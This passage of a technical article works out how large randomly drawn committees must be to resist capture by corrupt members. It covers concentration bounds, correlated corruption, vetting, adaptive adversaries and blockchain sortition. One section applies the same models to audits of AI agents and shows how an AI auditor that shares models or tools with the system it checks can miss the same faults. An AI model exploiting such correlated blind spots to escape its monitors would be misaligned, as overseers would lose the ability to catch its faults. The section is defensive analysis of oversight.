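For Zhang and colleagues' pool, this comes to 600. Consider a pool of 200 with 60 corrupt members, a majority threshold and a target risk of one in a million. Serfling's formula gives a committee of 94 instead of 173, and the exact calculation gives 77. In a pool of 10,000 with the same corrupt share, Serfling's formula saves only three members, because 173 people are a small part of the pool.

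In the pool of 200, a committee of 121 or more cannot have a corrupt majority, because that would take at least 61 corrupt people and there are only 60. Serfling's bound on the probability at 121 members is still about 3 in 100 billion. Bounds of this type don't account for the adversary running out of people, so in a small pool it is worth checking whether there are enough corrupt people to form a majority.

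Bardenet and Maillard slightly improve Serfling's result for committees larger than half the pool. Their bound reaches zero when the committee is the whole pool, but in the example of 1,000 people it also gives a committee of 600.

Their paper is more useful for panels that average scores. If scores range from a to b, Hoeffding's formula becomes

n ≥ (b − a)² × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is now the largest acceptable gap, in points, between the panel's average and the pool's. On a scale from 1 to 10, keeping the chance of a gap of one point or more in the adversary's favour to 1% takes 187 reviewers. This allows for the possibility that half the pool gives a 1 and half a 10. If the organiser knows that the scores have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, reduces the number to 49. That is still far more than the three or four reviewers a conference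 paper gets. The pool's average also includes the scores of its corrupt members, so a panel can match it closely and still be biased.

### Many committees

The sizes given so far limit the risk for one committee. To limit the risk for a series, an organiser can use the union bound. The chance that at least one committee is captured is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the committees are independent.

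Suppose the certification body expects 10,000 products and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that any panel is captured. Each panel then needs a risk target of one in ten billion. If 30% of the pool is corrupt, the Hoeffding size rises from 173 members to 288, and the exact size for a very large pool rises from 131 to 233. Keeping the overall risk at one in a million for 10,000 products therefore takes less than twice as many members per panel as it would for a single product.

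The union bound greatly overestimates the overall risk when the individual risks are large. The exact risk for one of the certification body's panels is 1.55%, so for 100 panels the union bound gives 155%, while the true risk of at least one capture is 79%. With strict targets the bound is almost exact, because its only error is counting cases with two or more captured committees more than once, and these are extremely rare.

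Blockchain designers often divide a whole pool into committees at once. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* multiplies the exact risk for one committee of 240 by the number of committees, 20, and finds that the risk of any committee being captured is less than 6 in 10 million. This union bound holds even though the committees aren't independent, since a corrupt member in one can't also sit in another.

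*How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* instead calculates the joint distribution of corrupt members over all the committees, and reports smaller committees for a given risk than earlier bounds allowed. At strict risk targets, little of that saving can come from replacing the union bound, which overcounts only when more than one committee is captured. Such cases are already rare with independent draws. They are even rarer if the pool has a fixed number of corrupt members, because a capture in one committee then makes a capture in another less likely. Calculating each committee's own risk more precisely can reduce committee sizes more.

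### Bits and nats

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The bound uses powers of the same base as the logarithm, e for nats and 2 for bits, and mixing the two can produce a formula that isn't a valid bound.

This is the likely source of the faulty bound e^(−n/12) in *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain*. The paper starts from the correct formula, e^(−nD), for a pool that is one third corrupt and a threshold of one half. The divergence is then

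D(½‖⅓) = ½ ln(3/2) + ½ ln(3/4) = 0.0589 nats = 0.0850 bits

One twelfth is 0.0833, just under the figure in bits, whereas the figure in nats is about one seventeenth.

For a target risk of one in a million, the printed bound gives a committee of 166 members. If the pool is very large and one third corrupt, the actual risk with that committee is 6.8 in a million. The correct divergence formula gives 235 members, although 193 are enough by the exact calculation.

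The mistake affects the paper's own results less than it affects anyone who copies the formula into another design, who will get committees that are too small. The paper's figures for committees of 240 come from the exact calculation. Its claim that the risk becomes negligible as the network grows, if committee size increases with the square of the logarithm of the network's size, also holds with 17 in place of 12.

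### Committees of varying size

In some blockchains, each member runs a private lottery to find out whether it is on the committee, and its chance of selection is proportional to its stake (the money it has deposited). The organiser then controls only the committee's expected size.

This method is called local sortition, and Gaži and colleagues give a bound for it. Under that bound, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a risk target of one in a million require an expected committee size of 2,920, compared with 691 for a committee of fixed size. Most of this gap comes from the bound rather than from the method itself.

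Once the lotteries have determined the committee's size, each seat is corrupt with probability β, as in an ordinary draw, so we can apply the Chernoff bound to each possible size and average the results. For a pool that is 40% corrupt and a majority threshold, an expected size of 684 is enough, compared with 677 by the same method for a fixed size. This assumes that the threshold is half of the members actually selected. If it is a fixed number of votes, a larger-than-expected committee gives the adversary more chances to reach it.

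### Fixed seats for large holders

A random draw creates risk because the committee's corrupt share varies around β. When members have unequal weight, an organiser can reduce this variation by filling some seats without a draw.

Gaži and colleagues give the example of a committee with 30 seats. One participant holds a third of the stake, and a great many small holders share the rest. The adversary can corrupt holders of a third of the total stake and needs half the seats to capture the committee. If every seat is drawn in proportion to stake, each has a one-in-three chance of being corrupt, and the chance of capture is 4.3%.

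Suppose instead that the large holder always gets exactly ten seats, and the organiser draws the other 20 from the small holders. An adversary who corrupts the large holder uses up its whole budget and gets only ten seats, fewer than the 15 it needs. If it corrupts small holders instead, it controls half of them and has a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 drawn seats.

Unequal votes reduce the risk further. If the large holder takes a single seat with a third of the voting power, 29 seats are left for small holders. The adversary then needs 22 of those 29 seats, and its chance of capturing the committee falls to 0.4%.

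The general formula follows from Hoeffding's. Let τ be the share of the stake that the fixed seats don't cover, so that the organiser draws only τn seats. The adversary still needs εn more seats than its proportional share, and it can gain them only in the draw, where they amount to a margin of ε/τ. Hoeffding's exponent becomes 2 × τn × (ε/τ)² = 2nε²/τ, and the size needed is

n ≥ τ × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

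Drawing fewer seats makes the draw less reliable, but the larger margin outweighs this effect because the margin is squared. If τ is smaller than ε, the draw can't give the adversary enough extra seats, so capture is impossible.

How much this helps depends on how concentrated the stake is. With equal votes, a holder gets a fixed seat only if it has at least 1/n of the stake, or 3.3% for a committee of 30. The weighted version starts at about half of that. Gaži and colleagues tested both on data from March 2023, again with a tolerance of ten percentage points. These are the committee sizes that give the same upper bound on the risk for Ethereum, where stake is highly concentrated:

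| Ordinary draw | Fixed seats, equal votes | Fixed seats, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 22 |
| 500 | 164 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 273 | 74 |

On Cardano, another blockchain, fixed seats with equal votes made almost no difference for committees below about 400. Cardano's reward rules discourage anyone from running a stake pool with more than about 0.25% of the total stake, so large operators run several pools and look like several small holders. The method worked much better when the researchers grouped pools that seemed to have the same owner, so an organiser needs reliable information about who controls each candidate.

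Weighted votes are also awkward for cryptographic procedures that give each member an equal share of a secret, though they are fine for a simple vote. Everyone knows in advance who will hold fixed seats, which is a drawback when capture is adaptive.

Anza, a company that develops software for the Solana blockchain, also lists a "low-variance sampling strategy" among the features of its Alpenglow protocol.

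### Drawing from separate groups

The certification body's auditors all have equal weight, so none qualifies for a fixed seat. The body can still reduce variation with a stratified draw, in which it divides the pool into groups and draws a set number from each.

Suppose the 400 auditors work in five offices of 80, and the body draws three from each office. If the 100 corrupt auditors make up all of one office and a quarter of another, the panel can have at most six corrupt members, which is fewer than the eight needed for capture. An ordinary random draw of 15 from the same pool has a 1.5% risk of capture.

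If every office has 20 corrupt auditors, the stratified draw has a 1.6% risk, slightly higher than the ordinary draw's. The offices are all alike, so there is no variation between them for stratification to remove. A manufacturer that can choose whom to corrupt will therefore spread its bribes evenly. Stratification helps when corruption is concentrated in particular groups, for instance because one office gets most of its work from the manufacturer.

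An organiser can use Hoeffding's bound to choose the committee's size. Gaži and colleagues prove the bound for any draw in which seats are filled independently and each member's expected number of seats is proportional to its weight. Different seats can be drawn from different lists, so the proof covers stratified draws with independent seats. Hoeffding's 1963 result extends the bound to draws without replacement within each group.

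The condition about proportions is essential. Suppose one office has only 40 auditors but gets five of the 15 seats so that the panel includes its specialists. The manufacturer corrupts all 40 of them, along with 60 of the other 360 auditors. It then has five certain votes and needs only three of the remaining ten. The corrupt share of the pool is still 25%, but the chance of capture is 22%.

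## What if the corrupt share is uncertain, or members are corrupted in groups?

The committee sizes so far assume that the organiser knows the corrupt share, β, and that members are not corrupted in groups. An error in β is the more obvious problem.

If 30% of a very large pool is corrupt, the divergence formula gives a majority committee of 159 members for a risk target of one in a million. The table shows the actual risk with 159 members if the organiser has misjudged the corrupt share.

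| True corrupt share | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07 in a million |
| 35% | 53 in a million |
| 40% | 0.54% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |

Underestimating the corrupt share by ten percentage points raises the risk about 80,000-fold. Overestimating it is much less harmful, because the committee is safe but more expensive than it needs to be. An organiser who plans for 40% when the true share is 30% draws 553 members when 131 would be enough (both by the exact calculation).

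### Vetting a sample

The organiser can estimate the corrupt share β by investigating a random sample of the pool. Suppose investigations always detect corruption, and the certification body investigates 60 auditors and finds none. If the pool is very large, the probability that a sample of 60 contains no corrupt auditors is (1 − β)⁶⁰. This probability is 5% when β is 4.9% and lower when β is larger, so 4.9% is the 95% upper confidence limit on β. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer, 5%.

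In the body's actual pool of 400, the limit falls to 18 corrupt auditors, or 4.5%, because the sample of 60 covers 15% of the pool. If the investigators find three corrupt auditors among the 60, the best estimate of the corrupt share is 5%, but the upper limit for a large pool rises to 12.4%.

A 95% limit is too weak to support a risk target of one in a million, but the organiser can apply the same target to the vetting. A pool that is more than 20.6% corrupt would produce 60 clean results less than once in a million times. For any smaller share, a committee of 65 that decides by majority meets the target by the divergence formula. Whatever the true share, there is then at most a one-in-a-million chance that the pool passes the vetting and the adversary captures the committee.

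In practice, vetting misses some corrupt members. If it detects only a fraction d of them, each person in the sample has probability dβ of being found corrupt, so the organiser has to divide the limits by d.

| Corrupt members that vetting detects | 95% limit | One-in-a-million limit | Committee size for the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 20.6% | 65 |
| 80% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 103 |
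| Half | 9.7% | 41.1% | 865 |
| One tenth | 48.7% | none | none |

If half of the corrupt members go undetected, the required committee size rises from 65 to 865. If a check detects a corrupt member only one time in ten, 60 clean results barely rule out a corrupt majority, even at the 95% level.

Measuring d is hard. The body could test its investigators on auditors it already knows to be corrupt, but those are the ones it caught, so they are probably easier to detect than the rest.

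Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. They propose that auditors pick pieces of research work at AI companies and question the responsible staff, without AI assistance, to check that somebody understands the work. If a fraction f of the work would fail, m random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. They give the number of audits needed:

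| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

All nine figures are correct. They also work in reverse, so 45 audits without a failure give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that the table assumes random selection and independent failures. When failures are rare, they advise auditors to rely on warning signs, since random audits would take too long to find a failure. But a sample of suspicious cases can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, so they want at least some audits to be random.

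The calculation also assumes that an audit detects every failure, but staff might hide some by rehearsing their answers. If the failure rate is 25% and an audit catches only half of the failures, the chance that 17 audits find at least one drops from 99% to 90%.

### Averaging over possible shares

After vetting, the organiser still has a range of possible values for β. The overall risk is the average of the risks for each value, weighted by how likely each is:

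P(capture) = w₁ × P(capture if β = β₁) + w₂ × P(capture if β = β₂) + …

Suppose the organiser thinks there is a 90% chance that β is 30% and a 10% chance that it is 40%. For a committee of 159, the overall risk is (0.9 × 0.07) + (0.1 × 5,400), or about 540 in a million, almost all of it from the 40% case.

Averaging the shares before calculating the risk gives a share of 31% and a risk of only 0.3 in a million, which is about 1,750 times too low. The risk rises so steeply with β that a share above the average adds far more risk than an equally likely share below it removes. To bring the averaged risk below one in a million, the committee needs 447 members, which is closer to the 553 needed for a share of 40% than to the 131 needed for 30%.

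A larger committee works in this example because both possible shares are below one half. Suppose instead that β is 30% with probability 99% and 60% with probability 1%. At 60%, the adversary captures nearly every large committee, so the overall risk approaches 1% as the committee grows, and no committee size brings it below about 0.97%. A slimmer corrupt majority would capture committees less often, but still more than half the time when the committee has an odd number of members.

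If the organiser wants a risk of one in a million, it must therefore be almost that certain that most of the pool is honest. It could also raise the voting threshold. A corrupt share of 60% is below two thirds, so under a two-thirds rule a larger committee would again reduce the risk of capture. However, one third of the votes would be enough to block a decision, and even the better of the two pools is 30% corrupt, which is close to that share.

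Vetting results can supply the weights for the average, given some starting opinion about β. Suppose the organiser initially treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 60 clean results, the averaged risk for a panel of 15 from a very large pool is 0.34 in a million if vetting detects every corrupt member and about 38 in a million if it detects half of them.

The adversary may also have corrupted the investigators. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and that corrupt investigators report every auditor as clean. With the same starting opinion, honest investigators would report 60 clean results in only one case out of 61. A clean report therefore raises the probability that the investigators are corrupt from 1% to 38%. If they are corrupt, the report contains no information about the pool and the chance of capture is back to one half, so the overall risk is 19%. This result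 depends heavily on the starting opinion. If the organiser had good reason to expect very little corruption, a clean report would be much less suspicious.

### Uncertainty has the same mathematics as correlation

Suppose a pool is equally likely to be 10% or 50% corrupt. The first member drawn has a 30% chance of being corrupt. If that member is corrupt, the pool is probably 50% corrupt, and the second member's chance of being corrupt rises to 43%. The seats are therefore correlated for an organiser who doesn't know which pool it has, even though they are independent within each pool.

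Now suppose the organiser knows the pool well, but before each vote a coin toss decides whether the manufacturer bribes 10% or 50% of the auditors. For a single panel, every probability is the same as before.

This is an example of de Finetti's theorem, named after the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem applies to a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes that could continue forever, where the probability of any set of results doesn't depend on their order. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew β from some distribution and then made each outcome "yes" independently with probability β. An organiser can therefore use one model, called a mixture, for both an uncertain corrupt share and influences that affect many members together.

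Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses this model to study voting among unreliable problem-solvers. If the mean of β is μ, the correlation between any two votes is

ρ = (variance of β) / (μ(1 − μ))

In the example, this is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. Aksu also proves that as the committee grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared factor makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. For capture, this is the probability that β is above the threshold. If the shared factor never pushes β past the threshold, a large enough committee can meet any risk target despite the correlation.

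The theorem is exact only for sequences that could go on forever. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) notes that a finite group guarantees only an approximation or a finite-population version. For example, the certification body draws its panel without replacement from 400 auditors, 100 of them corrupt, so the correlation between two seats is −1/399. A mixture can't produce a negative correlation, because the covariance between two seats in a mixture equals the variance of the corrupt share, which is never negative.

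Uncertainty about the corrupt share and correlation between members can pose the same risk to one panel but different risks over a series. Suppose there is a 1% chance that corrupt members form a majority large enough to win practically every vote. If that majority is a lasting feature of the pool, the manufacturer has a 1% chance of capturing nearly all of 100 panels. If it instead depends on a separate event for each panel, the manufacturer captures one panel in 100 on average and has a 63% chance of capturing at least one. Vetting the pool in advance helps only in the first case.

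### Common causes

The simplest model of correlated corruption has a single common cause. With probability γ, one event makes every member vote as the adversary wishes. Otherwise, each member does so independently with probability q. A given member is then corrupt with probability

μ = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the correlation between two members is

ρ = γ(1 − q) / μ

The chance of capture is γ plus (1 − γ) times the ordinary binomial risk with q as the corrupt share. A larger committee reduces only the binomial part.

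If γ = 1.1% and q = 9%, each member is corrupt with probability 10% and the correlation is 0.1. The chance of capturing a panel of 15 is then 1.1%. If members were corrupted independently with the same 10% probability, the chance would be 0.0034%, more than 300 times lower.

An organiser should subtract the risk of common-cause corruption from its risk target before choosing the committee size. Suppose the certification body wants a risk of at most 1%, and there is a 0.5% chance that the manufacturer has corrupted its management, which can tell every auditor how to vote. That leaves about 0.5% for the risk from the random draw. If a quarter of a very large pool is corrupt, the body needs a panel of 23, which brings the total risk to 0.96%. Adding 20 more auditors reduces the total to 0.52%. After that, protecting the management would reduce the risk more than hiring more auditors.

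*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the common-cause model to audits of AI agents. An AI auditor may share a model, software tools or a hosting service with the system it checks, and a fault in any of these can make both overlook the same problem. If each shared component causes such a failure independently, with its own probability, then γ is the probability that at least one does. Three components with a 1% chance each give γ = 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

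Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that every auditor misses a fault, assuming that a single honest alarm is enough to catch it. With k auditors, this chance is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which approaches γ as k grows. If the system and an independent auditor each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1%. So if γ is above 1%, one independent auditor is better than any number of auditors who share components with the system.

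The model comes from reliability engineering, where γ/μ is the "beta factor", the fraction of failures that have a common cause. (It is unrelated to the corrupt share β.) Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 0.90 for an auditor that uses the same AI model and tools as the system it checks, and 0.05 for one that shares no AI components with it and uses fixed checking rules. They describe these values as declared, not measured. The value for auditors with different models, 0.46, has an indirect empirical basis in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

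By the paper's calculation, an internal team with an AI auditor of the same type reports 5.9% of the faults that the system missed and that left a record in its logs. This is the auditor's 9.9% chance of catching such a fault, multiplied by an assumed 60% chance that the team reports it. The result depends heavily on the values chosen for the two assumptions, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating such figures as expected detection rates for real systems.

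Removing all shared components wouldn't necessarily remove the correlation either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from theoretical work in the 1980s, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Honest committee members can make correlated mistakes for the same reason, even if they have never met.

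### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise correlation is to ask how many independent votes would give an equally stable average. If each of n members is corrupt with probability μ, the corrupt share of an independent committee has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of members, the variance is

μ(1 − μ)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An independent committee has the same variance if its size is

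n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of votes. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, it is 6.3 for 15 members, 9.5 for 159 and 9.9 for 1,000. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many members there are, so the limit is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5.

### Members corrupted in groups

An adversary needs five corrupt members to capture a nine-seat panel that decides by majority. If each member is independently corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance of capture is 0.09%.

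Now suppose the nine members come from three firms, with three from each. The manufacturer corrupts each firm independently with probability 0.1, and all the members from a corrupt firm vote as it wishes. Two corrupt firms provide six of the nine votes, so the manufacturer needs to corrupt at least two firms. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, about 31 times the risk with independent members, even though each member is still corrupt with probability 0.1.

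Each member has a correlation of 1 with two of the other eight members and 0 with the other six, for an average of 0.25. The effective number of votes is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3, which is exact here because the panel behaves like three independent voters.

If the firms have unequal numbers of seats, the formula is less reliable.

| Seats held by each firm | Effective number of votes | Chance of capture |
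|---|---|---|
| Nine firms with 1 each | 9 | 0.09% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 | 4.8 | 0.86% |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 5, 2 and 2 | 2.5 | 10% |

In the last row, one firm has a majority by itself. The effective number falls only from 3 to 2.5, but the risk more than triples, to the same level as with a single auditor.

An organiser who knows the groups should therefore limit how many seats each group can hold, ideally to one. A stratified draw helps here because corruption affects whole firms at once, though it gave no benefit in the previous section, where the manufacturer spread its bribes evenly over the offices.

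A larger committee can't make up for a pool with too few groups. A pool of five equal firms has a corrupt majority if three or more firms are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.86%. The risk is the same even if everyone in the pool votes. With 25 equal firms, the risk of a corrupt majority is about 0.16 in a million.

The groups that matter are those an adversary could corrupt together, and they may not match the organisations that members belong to. For example, auditors at different firms may depend on the same client, and AI raters from different companies may make similar mistakes.

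### The effective number doesn't determine the risk

Putting the effective number of votes into the binomial formula can give the wrong chance of capture. The effective number matches only the variance of the committee's corrupt share, but capture depends on the far tail of that share's distribution, which can differ greatly between committees with the same variance.

Suppose each member is corrupt with probability 0.1 and the correlation between any two members is 0.1. A very large committee is then worth ten independent votes. The chance of capture is 0.16% if the adversary needs only a tie and 0.015% if it needs a majority.

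The actual risk depends on the mixture, and is 1.1% in the common-cause model. If β instead follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with the same mean and correlation, the parameters are 0.9 and 8.1, and β has a 0.29% chance of exceeding one half. Aksu's simulations use a third model, in which a normally distributed factor shifts every member's probability. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also uses a single factor of this kind.

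| Model with mean 0.1 and correlation 0.1 | Risk for a very large committee |
|---|---|
| Ten independent votes, ties count as capture | 0.16% |
| Beta mixture | 0.29% |
| Normally distributed factor | 0.46% |
| Common cause | 1.1% |

The true risk can also be lower than the risk calculated from the effective number. Suppose β is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. The correlation is then 1/21, so the effective number never exceeds 21, and 21 independent votes with a 30% corrupt share have a 2.6% chance of capture. But β is below one half in both cases, so the actual risk keeps falling as the committee grows. With 553 members, it is about one in two million.

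The mean and the correlation do set an upper limit on the risk. If V is the variance of β and ε is the margin between the mean share and the capture threshold, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(β ≥ θ) ≤ V / (V + ε²)

With a mean corrupt share of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1, V is 0.009 and the limit for majority voting is 5.3%. The risk nearly reaches this limit if there is about a 5% chance that slightly more than half the pool is corrupt and the corrupt share is otherwise about 8%. The common-cause model isn't the worst case, because its event corrupts everyone and an adversary can win a majority without the whole pool.

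An organiser who knew only the mean and the correlation could therefore say only that the risk for a very large committee is between zero and 5.3%. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million from these two numbers alone, the organiser would have to show that the correlation is below about two in a million, which no realistic amount of data could do.

A very large committee may be easier to capture than a single member. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that this can't happen with a beta mixture whose mean is below one half. In the example above, a very large committee's risk is 0.29%, compared with 10% for one member. But suppose there is a 19% chance that 52% of the pool is corrupt, and otherwise almost nobody is. A single member is still corrupt with probability 10%, but a very large committee is captured 19% of the time.

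To tell these models apart, the organiser needs to know how often three or more members fail together. In an example that Ghanem and Al-Bander credit to Taiko Toeda's replication of their work, each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between reviewers is about 0.44. The table shows how often all the reviewers miss the same fault under two models.

| Number of reviewers | Common cause | Beta mixture |
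|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models predict the same miss rates for one and two reviewers, so data on pairs can't distinguish them. They start to differ at three reviewers, and at nine the common-cause model predicts about five times as many missed faults. As reviewers are added, the miss rate never falls below 4.6% under that model but continues towards zero under the beta mixture. A three-reviewer rate alone can't distinguish a small lower limit from none, because a mixture in which every reviewer is certain to miss the same 1% of faults gives 3.33%, close to the beta mixture's 3.20%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend testing panels of increasing size on faults planted by the experimenters.

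## What changes when the adversary acts during or after the draw?

Every committee size so far is based on static capture, which means that who is drawn is independent of who is corrupt. An adversary can break that independence by interfering during the draw, so that the choice of panel depends on who is corrupt, or by acting afterward and choosing whom to corrupt based on who was drawn.

In *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025) make the same distinction between static and adaptive adversaries. Their adaptive adversary can keep choosing whom to corrupt as the protocol runs, based on the random choices made so far.

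### Before the draw

Before a fair draw, the adversary can corrupt anyone it likes without breaking the assumption. If everyone has equal weight, it doesn't matter which 100 auditors it corrupts. The adversary can still increase β.

The adversary can register fake candidates. If 3,000 people in a pool of 10,000 are corrupt and the adversary adds 1,000 invented ones, the corrupt share rises from 30% to 36%. For a majority vote and a risk target of one in a million, the committee size given by Hoeffding's bound then rises from 173 to 372. In *Algorand*, a paper on the blockchain of that name, Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017) prevent this by weighting each user by the money in their account, so splitting the money between invented users doesn't increase the expected number of seats.

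Independence fails if the adversary can predict the draw. If the certification body seeds its random-number program with the date, the manufacturer can run the draw a month early and approach only the auditors who will be on the panel. This is adaptive capture, even though it happens before the official draw.

### Choosing among several draws

Suppose the manufacturer may object to a panel, and the body then draws another. The union bound applies as it does to a series of products, so a choice among r panels multiplies the risk by at most r. With panels of 15, a manufacturer that can choose among ten succeeds 14% of the time. With unlimited objections it eventually succeeds, after about 65 panels on average.

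If the organiser can limit r, the number of attempts, a larger committee solves the problem. With a 30% corrupt share, majority voting and a risk target of one in a million, even a million attempts only double the Hoeffding size, from 173 to 346.

Drawing a new panel after a deadlock also gives the adversary another chance, but a limited one, because the adversary can force a deadlock only if the panel has enough corrupt members. Under the two-thirds rule, the manufacturer can block about 14% of panels of 15. If the body replaces every deadlocked panel, the overall chance of capture is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.14), an increase of about a sixth.

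Some repeated draws are less visible, such as those in Algorand, where each decision goes through numbered steps and each step has its own committee. An attacker could search for a step number where it holds enough seats, then forge a record in which the decision ended at that step. Gilad and colleagues allow for this search when they set the committee size. For an expected committee size above 1,000, they put the attacker's chance of success at each step below 2⁻¹⁶⁶, or about one in 10⁵⁰.

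### Public randomness

Publishing the source of the randomness makes a draw easier to check. The body could close its list of eligible auditors, publish the numbered list and a formula for choosing from it, and then apply the formula to the result of next Saturday's national lottery. That result is the seed, the number that determines the draw. Nobody knows it when the list closes, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards.

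Without a trusted outside source of randomness, the members have to produce the seed themselves. They could each submit a sealed number, then open all the numbers and add them up. But the last person to open already knows the others' numbers and can refuse to open their own if they dislike the result. If the organiser then leaves that number out, the last person has chosen between two draws. Ten colluding people who open last can choose among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 draws.

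Algorand has a smaller version of this problem. In each round, the user who proposes the next block of transactions also calculates a new seed from the old one and a secret key. The proposer can't choose the result, but if it submits an invalid block, everyone instead calculates the seed from the old one by a fixed public formula. A corrupt proposer can work out both seeds in advance and pick the better one.

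If the last k proposers before a draw are all corrupt, they can choose among up to 2^k seeds. But long runs of corrupt proposers are rare. If each proposer is corrupt with probability 20%, the adversary has about 1.33 seeds to choose from on average, so this choice raises the risk by at most a third. Algorand also changes the seed used for selection only once every several rounds, which gives the adversary fewer opportunities.

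### Verifiable random functions

A public seed lets everyone, including the adversary, calculate who is on the committee. A verifiable random function (VRF) lets each person find out privately whether they have a seat and prove it later.

Each user's computer runs a verifiable random function (VRF) on the user's secret key, the public seed and the name of the role, such as "committee member, round 40, step 3". The VRF returns a number and a proof. If the number is below a published cut-off, the user has a seat. To fill about 159 seats from a pool of 10,000, the cut-off would let 1.59% of users through. When the user votes, they attach the number and the proof, which anyone can check with the user's matching public key.

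Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2020), in *Not a COINcidence*, list three properties that a VRF must have:

- **Pseudorandomness.** Without the secret key, nobody can distinguish the number from a random one. An adversary therefore can't tell which honest users have seats.
- **Verifiability.** Anyone can check a correct result with the public key, so an honest member can prove that they have a seat.
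- **Uniqueness.** Nobody can find two valid results for the same key and input. Otherwise a corrupt user could keep producing numbers until one fell below the cut-off.

Users must also register their keys before anyone knows the seed. If they could choose keys afterwards, a corrupt user would need only about 63 attempts to find a key that wins a seat. All 3,000 corrupt users in the pool could then give themselves seats, while only about 111 of the 7,000 honest users would win one.

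Gilad and colleagues therefore use keys and account balances from well before the seed, such as a day or a week earlier. However, some users will have moved their money in the meantime and no longer have anything to lose if the system fails. A certification body that froze its list of auditors early would have a similar problem with people who had since left.

### Feige's lightest-bin protocol

A group can also choose a committee without a seed, secret keys or a trusted organiser. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, use a protocol by the computer scientist Uriel Feige. With a pool of N people and a committee of at most n, it has three steps:

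1. Set up N/n bins, rounded up to a whole number.
2. Each person picks a bin at random and announces the choice to everybody.
3. The people in the bin with the fewest members form the committee.

The adversary can let the honest people announce their bins first and then place its own people in any bins. But if it puts too many into one bin, that bin is no longer the lightest. To win a majority, it has to find a bin that very few honest people chose, add slightly more corrupt people than there are honest ones, and use the rest of its people to make the other bins heavier.

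The bound follows from the number of honest people in a bin, which is (1 − β)n on average. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that one particular bin falls short of this by εn or more is at most e^(−ε²n / (2(1 − β))). The adversary can use whichever bin falls short, so the union bound multiplies this probability by the number of bins:

P(capture) ≤ (N/n) × e^(−ε²n / (2(1 − β)))

For a pool of 10,000, a corrupt share of 0.3, a margin of 0.2 and a risk target of one in a million, the smallest committee that satisfies the bound has 584 members. For a trusted lottery, Hoeffding's formula gives 173.

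About 100 of the 584 members are needed because the adversary can choose among 17 or 18 bins. The rest of the difference arises because the number of honest people varies more in a bin than in a committee of fixed size, and the adversary can fill any gap. The bound also overstates the size needed. A direct calculation of the distribution of honest people in each bin shows that 22 bins are enough, which gives a committee of at most 454 members. The comparable figure for a trusted lottery is about 131.

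The protocol is unsuitable for small panels. If the certification body used it to choose about 15 of its 400 auditors, it would need 27 bins, with an average of 11 honest auditors in each. With so many bins, one usually has six or fewer honest auditors. The manufacturer could use its 100 auditors to capture the panel about 80% of the time, compared with 1.5% in a fair draw.

The protocol remains secure even if the adversary has unlimited computing power, because it uses no cryptography. But it requires everyone to see the same announcements, and Cohen, Haitner and colleagues assume static corruption throughout. The announcements reveal who is on the committee, so an adversary that can still corrupt people would know whom to target.

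### Corrupting a published committee

A committee of 159 drawn fairly from a pool of 10,000 that is 30% corrupt has about 48 corrupt members on average, and a majority is 80. If the organiser publishes the names while the adversary can still corrupt people, the adversary needs to corrupt only about 32 more members, or 0.3% of the pool, to control a majority.

Before the draw, the adversary would have needed another 2,000 people for even odds of a majority, more than 60 times as many.

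The number of further members the adversary needs is about (θ − β)n, so doubling the committee only doubles it. In a static model, by contrast, doubling the committee roughly squares the probability of capture, turning one in a million into one in a trillion. Against adaptive capture, size alone gives only linear protection. (How much the adversary must pay for each extra member is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

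### Secret members who vote once

Algorand's main defence is to keep the members' identities secret until they vote. Each user runs the private lottery described above and says nothing if they lose. Winners send their votes together with their proofs, so an adversary learns who they are only after they have voted.

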